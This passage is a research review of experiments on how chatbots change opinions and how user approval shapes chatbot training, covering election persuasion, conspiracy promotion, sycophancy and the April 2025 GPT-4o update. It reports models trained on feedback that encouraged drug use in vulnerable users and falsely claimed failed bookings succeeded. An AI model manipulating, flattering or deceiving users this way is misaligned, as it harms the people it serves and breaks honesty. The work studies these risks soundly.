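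## Experiments on chatbots and opinion change

Most randomized experiments with chatbots test only the influence half of the loop, which is whether talking to a chatbot changes what a person thinks. They can test influence more directly than the feed experiments can, because researchers decide what the chatbot argues for and ask people the same question just before and just after the conversation.

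### Conversations designed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told each model which side to argue for. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

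In conversation, GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, moved people about 10.5 points towards its side. A 200-word message written by the same model moved people about 7 points, so the conversation was 52% more persuasive. For the older GPT-4o, the advantage of conversation was 41%. When the researchers contacted people from the GPT-4o experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

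The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it data about the user added only about 0.4 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Lin and colleagues reported similar experiments on elections in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 voters explained their preferences in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to a chatbot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine, six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. AEI, an American think tank, puts the shift among Trump supporters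 at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020.

The effects were larger, up to 10 points, before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of both papers, says that about one in ten respondents in those countries changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He cautions that people may not vote as they intend. By 2024 most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump, which would make them harder for a chatbot to persuade. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

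*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found a more persistent effect. In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Support for benefits of this kind rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and was still 0.21 points higher five weeks later, or 57% of the original effect. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive at both times.

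Newer models have pulled ahead of such human competition. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares models with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. The models' advantage was about five points, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

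People may also resist a chatbot less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing because they thought an AI's position was fixed.

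In the tuition experiment, however, Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that called itself human and one that called itself an AI. Perhaps people defend their views on immigration whoever is asking, but have less reason to defend their views on exercise.

### Raising belief in conspiracy theories

A chatbot can persuade people even when it is wrong. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking classified about nine in ten of these theories as false.

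The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. In a separate experiment, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

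True arguments had some advantage. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people when the chatbot argued against a theory, but in only 7% when it argued for one. The advantage grew when Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points but lowered it by 11.0, about as much as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

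The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. Right after the persuasion in the first experiment, another chatbot conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But people who use a misleading chatbot in everyday life will seldom get a correction within minutes.

Participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments higher than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also increased more after talking to it. One reason may be that they had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them. Training a chatbot on these ratings would have favoured the version that spread false beliefs.

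### Influence without an instruction to persuade

In all of these experiments, the chatbot had instructions to change people's minds. Commercial chatbots normally have no such instructions, but they do supply facts, which appear to account for most of the persuasive effect.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the instructions of a chatbot talking to people about conspiracy theories they believed. One version had instructions to provide relevant facts and counterarguments, but none to persuade. It lowered belief by 11.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 15.3), about as much as a version told to persuade. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument was much less effective. The version without instructions to persuade was still not neutral, because its instructions to offer counterarguments led it to present facts against the conspiracy theories.

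An experiment in *PNAS Nexus* (2026) was closer to everyday use. Its 1,912 participants read summaries of historical events from either GPT-4o or Wikipedia. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries, which were generated without a request for any political slant, then expressed somewhat more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia's. The result does not show which source is closer to neutral. If Wikipedia's articles leaned slightly to the right on these events, balanced summaries would have produced the same pattern.

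A summary can influence readers through what it includes and how it frames the subject, even if every sentence is true. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) describes an experiment with deliberately biased chatbots, which often reframed topics to persuade users. A deployed chatbot's slant may also vary between users. Princeton CITP found that ChatGPT's answers lean slightly towards a user's own party when its memory is on.

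### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In a survey experiment, researchers present participants with a persuasive text or conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls this enforced exposure and notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. Outside experiments, users choose what to discuss and may never mention politics.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose the subject. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

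- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

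The most likely explanation is that the topic rarely came up. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails, fix a spreadsheet and plan dinner gives it few chances to discuss economic policy. If a covert exchange worked as well as an open conversation (0.36 SD), the average effect of 0.034 SD would mean that only about 9% of people had one (0.034 / 0.36). If everyone had one, each exchange must have been about a tenth as effective as an open conversation.

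The truth could easily lie between these cases. A user who asks about a payslip might get two sentences on tax policy, whereas an open conversation stays on the subject for several minutes. Two sentences can hold only a few claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Fading probably also explains some of the gap. The open conversation came last, while a remark from the second week had six weeks to wear off by the end of the eight weeks. But if the open conversation's effect faded as it did in the British experiment, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, still four times the covert effect.

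Hiding the chatbot's purpose probably did not make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw the chatbot's persuasive instructions before the conversation. This made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. In *Just the Facts*, simply telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them had no detectable effect. Both results suggest that a covert chatbot with as many opportunities to persuade as an open one should have done at least as well.

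The true covert effect could be zero or well above 0.034 SD. With three equal groups and no dropouts, a simple comparison of two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, although adjusting for people's initial views would narrow it. The top of that rough range is 0.12 SD, a third of the open conversation's effect and about the same as the shift in the X experiment after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. A feed has more chances to influence opinion because it can show political posts every day, even if the user never raises the subject.

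Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is a good argument about people who use chatbots for things other than politics, but it applies less to someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for, because that person started the political conversation and may be ready to listen.

The experiment also covered only one policy. A chatbot that slanted its answers on taxes, schools, policing and foreign affairs would have more chances to change opinions, even if its effect on any one opinion stayed small. Because Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's view, it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. If 50% supported the policy, the two shifts could cancel out in the average. A chatbot with the same slant for everyone would push them all in the same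 direction, so an equally small effect could change the overall level of support.

### Repeated conversations and growing bias

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) fixed the number of conversations by scheduling them. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same language model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics, and health misinformation. Each session had ten turns, and the researchers told the model never to let the user change the subject.

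After every session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had altered their views and how firmly they still held their original ones. They also said how they would divide €100 between themselves and a relevant charity. Researchers can use the dataset to follow the same person's arguments and reported changes of mind over several weeks, which is not possible with single-conversation experiments.

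However, these ratings cannot be added up to measure opinion shift. Someone who reports a change of 20 after each session may have moved a little further every week, or may have moved once and kept reporting it. Asking participants each week how strongly they agreed with a fixed statement would distinguish these cases. The study also had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and the final sample included only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered. Those who stayed for all four debates may have enjoyed arguing with a chatbot more than those who left.

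A chatbot's effect on opinions can appear to grow after the conversations end. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 50 people each talked to a persuasive chatbot, which argued about moral questions, and to a neutral one. An index of movement towards the persuasive chatbot's position rose from 0.087 immediately afterwards to 0.158 two weeks later. But the index for the neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between them grew only from 0.107 to 0.128. That increase is far too small to establish growth in a sample of this size. The experiment is better evidence that some effect remained after two weeks.

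Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied growing bias more directly in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants glanced at 12 faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. The participants leaned slightly towards "sad", choosing it 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

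A classifier can exaggerate a bias in this way because its training rewards the most likely answer. If people call an ambiguous set of faces sad 53% of the time, a model predicts their answers best by calling it sad every time.

Another group then did the same task and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. They began with no bias but came to choose "sad" about 56% of the time. Biases grew more in these interactions with AI than when people interacted with one another, partly because of how people regard AI systems. Participants often did not realise how much the system had influenced them.

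This is a small-scale feedback loop in which a small human bias becomes a larger machine bias and then passes to people who did not have it. The result may not hold for political opinions, because a person who has just seen 12 unfamiliar faces has no long-held view of them to defend, no friends who disagree, and nothing to lose by accepting the classifier's answer.

### From one conversation to a population

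Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most chatbot experiments measure only acceptance. Reports from the 2026 US midterm elections suggest how hard it is to get people to receive a message. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at a Democratic consulting firm says that more than three million text messages led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and the firm's chatbots, or roughly 12 per thousand messages. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

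The effect on a whole population depends on how many people a chatbot reaches, how often the topic arises, how far each exposure moves them, and how quickly the effect fades. If exposures simply add up and the same share of the total fades every month, the average shift in the population eventually settles at

average shift = reach × exposures per month × effect per exposure / (1 − share left after a month)

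This illustrative calculation uses invented figures for the town with the cycle-lane dispute. Support for the lane is on a scale from 0 to 100, and 40% of any shift is assumed to remain after a month.

A campaign invites every resident of a town to talk to a persuasive chatbot. 1.2% do so, once each, and the conversation shifts their opinions by 10 points. This raises the town's average by 0.12 points, but the increase shrinks to about 0.05 points within a month.

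Half of the residents also use an ordinary assistant whose answers slightly favour the lane. The topic comes up once every two months, and each exposure moves a user by 0.3 points. The average shift across the town settles at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.125 points. Each exposure has about a thirtieth of the effect of the campaign's conversation, but the assistant shifts the town's average opinion just as far, and the shift lasts for as long as people use it. If the topic came up five times a month, the shift would be 1.25 points.

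Such shifts would be hard to find in election results, because polling errors of several points, which have many causes, would hide a shift of a tenth of a point. Tadepalli sees no sign of AI persuasion in the midterms, pointing out that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. However, this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations with chatbots.

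The calculation is most sensitive to the assumption that 60% of the remaining opinion change fades every month, which existing experiments cannot check. Under this assumption, an average user has moved 0.15 points after one month and 0.21 after two, out of an eventual 0.25, so an eight-week experiment would capture most of the effect.

But a single survey a month later would also find 40% of the effect remaining if 60% had worn off in the first weeks and the rest were permanent. Each month would then add a lasting 0.06 points per user. After ten years, users would have moved 7.2 points and the town 3.6, nearly 30 times as far as in the original calculation. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to survey the same people several times over at least a year after one conversation.

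Each repeated exposure may also have less effect than the last, as Trilling suggested for news articles, and opponents of the lane will meanwhile be making their own arguments.

### The missing retraining step

Almost none of these experiments retrain a chatbot on data from the people whose opinions it changed, so they do not show whether the retrained chatbot would shift opinions more, less or in a different direction.

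Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to adding that step. They used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's belief. A chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of the open-source models they tested by 2.3 points on average. A small model with eight billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because there was less variety among the replies to choose from.

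In the terms of Kasirzadeh and Evans, this is evidence that real people's responses can be used to train a system to influence opinions. The researchers tested the improved chatbots on new participants but did not train another version on the results, so the feedback loop was not completed. They also rewarded belief change directly, measuring it with surveys before and after the conversations. Developers of ordinary chatbots seldom have such surveys and would have to rely on users' ratings or behaviour.

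Even when a chatbot changes both people's behaviour and their beliefs, their behaviour can be a poor guide to their beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. People who said they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, but reported learning was not strongly linked to signing. A chatbot trained to increase signatures could therefore get better at this without changing more people's opinions.

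## User judgement as the standard for training and evaluation

A developer could score a chatbot by petition signatures or by many other human responses. Whichever response the developer chooses becomes the ground truth, meaning the answers or ratings counted as correct in training and evaluation. If an earlier version of the system has changed the people who supply it, the developer will train and grade the next version by their changed answers.

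### How judgements become labels

A label is the answer recorded as correct for a training example or test question. In an engagement log, the label is whatever the person did next. Nie and colleagues, for example, recorded whether a user continued chatting within ten minutes of a reply. An earlier system can alter such behaviour by changing whom people follow or how late they stay up, as well as what they believe.

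User ratings, such as thumbs and hearts, look more like considered judgements, but they also depend on habit. Nie and colleagues found that people often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured wordy answers over questions. An earlier chatbot could also change what users expect. After a year with an assistant that praises every plan, a user may find an ordinary reply cold. People who dislike the praise may stop rating it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery and then kept to practical tasks. Ratings of personal conversations would then come from a different mix of users and no longer include their disapproval.

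Paid raters follow written guidelines that determine much of how they grade. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) contains some grading instructions that penalise answers for dwelling on obstacles and others that penalise them for mirroring the user's views. A candid reply could lose marks under the first set and gain them under the second. But raters also read feeds and use chatbots at home, so a deployed system can influence their judgements even if the guidelines never change.

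Some evidence suggests that raters' past judgements predict their later ones poorly. Nie and colleagues had annotators chat with a character and choose between two replies at each turn. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the same reply as the annotators 61% of the time in that month's batch. In three later batches, the last from December, agreement was 50% to 51%, about the level expected by chance. The guidelines had barely changed, but the conversations had, so the drop does not prove that the annotators' standards changed. Showing September's replies to December's annotators would have tested that.

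A survey or vote can also define the acceptable answer. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of them. The 11 chatbots tested sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, which the researchers count as sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. They add that the human answers they used probably reflect American norms and do not define ideal behaviour. If Reddit's voters began to consult chatbots that side with the writer, their verdicts might soften, and the same chatbots would look less sycophantic.

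### A label that flips

Suppose the newspaper in the town with the cycle-lane dispute adds a chatbot to its app. When someone asks about the lane, the chatbot always leads with the case for it. To test whether this is fair, the developers ask readers to choose between that answer and one that leads with the case against. Everyone prefers the answer that leads with their own side, and the developers record the majority's choice as the correct label.

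At first, 48% of readers favour the lane. The chatbot fails the question because its answer differs from the majority's. A year of exposure to the app then raises support by five points, so 53% favour the lane when the developers repeat the survey. The label changes, and the chatbot passes with the same answer it gave before.

Training on the new label rewards the slanted answer, which training on the original label would have discouraged, so the next chatbot repeats the error and readers go on seeing it. This is a performatively stable point, since retraining on data that the model helped to produce yields the same model. The next model may also generalise from the label and lead with the case for bus lanes or parking charges, on which readers' views have not moved.

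Only questions with closely divided opinion can flip in this way. If a test had 100 questions with support spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a five-point rise in support on every question would flip five labels. More labels would probably flip on a test of political neutrality, because it concentrates on disputed questions.

Recording the share of votes instead of the winner would preserve the true size of the change, but training can reintroduce the jump. A common kind of reward model, used by Nie and colleagues, scores answers so that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. As the share preferring the answer that favours the lane rises from 48% to 53%, the gap moves from log(48/52) = −0.08 to log(53/47) = +0.12. This change is small, but a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will switch completely.

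Requiring raters to agree can amplify a shift in opinion that they share. When Nie and colleagues kept only comparisons on which three annotators were unanimous, they got a clearer test of their reward models, because agreement removes individual carelessness, though not a shared shift. If 48% of raters favour the lane, three random raters who agree will favour it 44% of the time, since 0.48³ / (0.48³ + 0.52³) = 0.44. If 53% favour it, the figure is 59%, so a five-point shift in opinion becomes a 15-point shift in the labels.

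### Learning which users are easy to please

In the cycle-lane example, nobody trained the chatbot to win votes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train a model directly on user approval. A language model chatted with users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the conversations that users liked most and least, then repeated the process with the new version.

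The model had been safety-trained and at first behaved well almost all the time. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

Most real people would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, encouraged their harmful wishes, and gave everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

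Such a model is hard to detect. In a random sample of 100 users, there is a 13% chance that none belongs to the vulnerable 2%, and a standard benchmark may contain nobody like them. Williams and colleagues found that their model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests were no different after training.

Two remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from that data often worked better, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to replace lies about failed bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

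The researchers wrote the simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiment does not show how common such weaknesses are. Each conversation also had new users, so the model learned to find users who were easy to please but could not make them easier to please over several rounds. Paid raters should be harder to exploit, since a chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will grade its answer.

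### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, OpenAI released and then withdrew the ChatGPT update that had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The company's published account shows that user approval was a misleading guide for evaluating the model as well as for training it.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version of GPT-4o to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Scores on its standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the chatbot's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. OpenAI said that the launch had been the wrong decision and promised to let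 doubts like the testers' block a release even when user tests look good.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

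The episode is good evidence that approval can be a poor standard, but weak evidence of a feedback loop, because the update was live for only a few days and OpenAI did not report whether anyone's opinions or expectations had changed.

Han and colleagues at Meta had similar trouble. They built a model to predict users' heart reactions. Across ten chatbots, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users actually gave, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Their most strongly optimised chatbot earned 28% more hearts but scored 16% lower on helpfulness as paid annotators had defined it.

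A reward model trained on annotators' preferences can also mislead. One such model predicted that replies from the twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' character chatbot would win 70.7% of comparisons, but users engaged with that version less. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the chatbot had learned to score well on the kind of conversations used to train the reward model without improving in general. They now treat predicted win rates above 65% as a warning. In this case users' behaviour revealed the reward model's error, whereas at OpenAI the testers had noticed a problem that the user trials missed.

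### Approval from people whose views have just changed

People usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher than the other group rated the critical chatbot's.

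Training on those ratings would favour the chatbot that left people more confident. The experiment had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the sycophantic version raising people's confidence and how much from the critical one lowering it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same problem in real ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and had a language model flag those that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Many of these users said they regretted it,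 so people seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm.

These comparisons are between different conversations, so Sharma and colleagues do not know how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. Someone who comes looking for agreement may rate any answer generously. Severe potential to distort beliefs was also rare, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

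Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. The raters may have changed, rather than conversations in general. As chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, for instance, fewer people have a reason to complain, and conversations about personal troubles make up a larger share of those that are still rated.

Whether training amplifies a taste for flattery depends on the reward model. A simple way to optimise is to generate N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for persuasion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses N to measure how hard developers are optimising. Suppose that a quarter of a chatbot's answers are flattering and the reward model always scores those slightly higher. With N = 4, the chosen answer is flattering 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and with N = 16, 99% of the time.

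Real reward models are less consistent. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite overreach. Selecting the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates did not much change how often harmful deference occurred. The model had not simply reproduced the approval of such answers seen in users' raw thumbs ratings, but it did little to prevent them either.

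*Position* (2026), which calls for chatbots that serve users' well-being, argues that labels rewarding affirmation teach models to confuse emotional support with agreement. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) tries to make the reward harder to game by predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. This could reveal regret that users feel a week later, but not a false belief that they are happy with.

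### Human labels that come from a chatbot

Some raters submit a language model's judgement instead of their own. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, relied on language models to write text. The estimate dates from 2023, when the tools were much weaker and less familiar. It also covers writing, which takes more effort than choosing between two answers, so the rate for preference labels could be quite different.

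When raters copy a chatbot's answers, the majority label can change even if nobody's opinion does. In the earlier example, 48% favour the cycle lane. If 35% of raters pass on the answer of a chatbot that always favours it, the recorded share becomes 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.48, or 66%. Only 4% of raters would need to do this to create a majority. Developers who train the next chatbot on these labels are then teaching it to agree with the previous one, though they believe the labels reflect people's opinions.

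Quality checks may not catch crowd workers who secretly use a chatbot. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an annotation experiment that screened crowd workers with test questions on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed. Such questions expose carelessness, but a good language model would probably pass. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, while the study's 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A worker who used a chatbot could therefore look more reliable than an honest one.

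The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage this. That makes it harder to submit a generated paragraph, but a worker can still read a chatbot's answer on a phone and click the matching button.

### Heavy users and everyone else

Even honest judgements depend on who gives them. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. A developer deciding which feed to offer would therefore get a different answer from the general public than from the heaviest users.

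Engagement data automatically give heavy users extra weight. Suppose heavy users are 20% of people but account for 60% of the hours spent on social media. Chronological feeds lead by 20 points if each person counts equally, but weighting people by their hours reduces that lead to seven points.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interprets the poll as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. That may be right, but the figures fit other explanations equally well. The figures imply that people who prefer the algorithm are about twice as likely to be among the heaviest users as people who prefer chronological order. The same difference would appear if nobody's taste had changed and people who liked the algorithm stayed online longer, or if people who disliked it cut back. Sky TG24 also notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, which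 may affect how much people use social media.

According to Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026), a study by Gallup and the Kettering Foundation found that 57% of Americans who spend five or more hours a day on social media consider democracy the best form of government, compared with 73% of those who use it for less than an hour and 72% of non-users. Social media may have weakened heavy users' support for democracy, or people who were already disillusioned may spend more time there. Surveying each person once cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it does not show what heavy users thought before they became heavy users or what they would have thought otherwise.

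The wording of survey questions also matters. When YouGov's *Social Media Preferences* let people rate each kind of feed separately, 76% called chronological feeds good and 48% called algorithmic feeds good. Many people evidently approve of both, which they can't express when a question makes them choose one.

### Whose judgement should count

If a recommendation system may have changed its users, its developer has to decide which of their judgements to use. Formal objectives, such as scoring by a person's original or current view, do not settle this, because choosing an objective already means choosing which judgement to use. For example, if a reader opposed a cycle lane in January but supports it in June, after months of using a newspaper's app, scoring by their original view means using the January judgement.

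The best argument for counting her present judgement is that people change their minds for good reasons. The council halved its estimate of the cost in April, and she may have learned this from the app. Nobody would tell her to ignore a fact because a newspaper had chosen to print it. Using her January opinion instead would also preserve any mistakes she was making then. Han and colleagues add that expert annotators apply researchers' definitions of quality, while users have their own goals and values. On this view, overruling users replaces their preferences with the developer's.

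But users' present judgements also reflect satisfaction that the system itself has created, as Cheng and colleagues' ratings illustrate, so judgements made before exposure are preferable. January's readers may have been wrong about the lane, but the app could not have influenced them, so it cannot raise its score by changing their views. Their judgements also provide a fixed standard for comparing successive versions of the app.

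However, a standard based on users' earlier opinions becomes outdated. In January, readers did not know about the new cost estimate and had no opinion on a subject that first came up in May. Someone who has used feeds for ten years may have no relevant opinion from before exposure, and her January opinions came partly from older feeds, advertisements and friends.

If the standard is the reader's judgement after informed reflection, her opinions in January and June are both provisional. The developer would ask what she thinks once she knows the facts, has heard both sides, understands how the app chose her articles and has had time to consider. People already distinguish between their immediate and considered judgements. Sharma and colleagues describe some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them and then said things like "it wasn't me". Their later view seems a better guide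 to what they value than their approval when they pressed send.

Someone must still decide which facts count, which arguments to present and when the reader has reflected enough. Whoever decides gains some of the influence that the standard was meant to take away from the app, especially if a chatbot supplies the briefing. Users also do not always reflect, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs in the conversations with Claude kept them. Even well-informed people who have thought hard about a cycle lane can disagree about it.

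### Facts and values

The choice matters less when evidence outside the ratings can settle the question. Even if every user believed the chatbot's lie about a booking and gave it a thumbs-up, the airline's database would still show that there was no ticket. The cost of the lane can also be checked, although a developer has to find a reliable source and keep it up to date.

Raters' judgements are most of the evidence on questions such as whether the lane is worth its cost, who behaved badly in a quarrel, or how much to value democracy. If a system has changed those judgements, there may be nothing independent to compare them with.

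Many disputes involve both kinds of question. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince her that the land is degraded scrub, or it might pressure her into ranking economic needs above conservation. A survey of the site would expose the false belief but not the pressure. In the cycle-lane town, a developer could give readers the correct cost and ask them again. If some readers then dropped their opposition, it would have rested on a factual mistake. Those who still objected might be doing so because of their values, distrust of the council or some other belief the developer had not checked.

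A developer could also stop looking for one correct answer to questions of value. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default cannot suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Letting each person choose how the chatbot behaves would keep a majority from imposing its taste on everyone else. But each user's present judgement would then become the standard for the chatbot she talks to most.

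## Comparing users with an unaffected population

If developers use users' present judgement as the standard, they cannot tell whether a system suits its users or has changed them to suit it. To find out, they need to estimate what users would have thought without the system. Among the newspaper app's readers, support for the cycle lane rose from 40% to 48% by June, but it would have reached 46% without the app, so the app raised support by two percentage points.

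### Four candidate baselines

The cheapest baseline is the January survey, taken before the launch. If researchers question the same readers again in June, changes in the makeup of the group cannot distort the result. But the comparison attributes all eight points of change to the app, when the app caused only two and the news caused the rest. This error tends to grow the longer the system runs. The baseline is also unavailable if nobody surveyed readers before the launch.

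People who never used the app heard the same news. Suppose their support rose from 50% to 54%, while readers' support rose from 40% to 48%. Comparing the two groups only in June would suggest that the app had lowered support by six points. Comparing the changes is better. Readers moved by eight points and non-readers by four, which suggests an effect of four points. The true effect is two points, because readers would have moved by six anyway. Perhaps more of them pay council tax and cared about the cost. The method is accurate only if both groups would have changed equally without the app. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to. Once nearly everyone uses a system, the remaining non-users may also be unusual.

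A long-term holdout avoids this problem. The newspaper randomly chooses, say, 5% of its new readers and keeps them off the app for a year or more, which gives small effects time to build up through many rounds of retraining. The holdout has to start with new readers because switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the opinions of people who had already used it.

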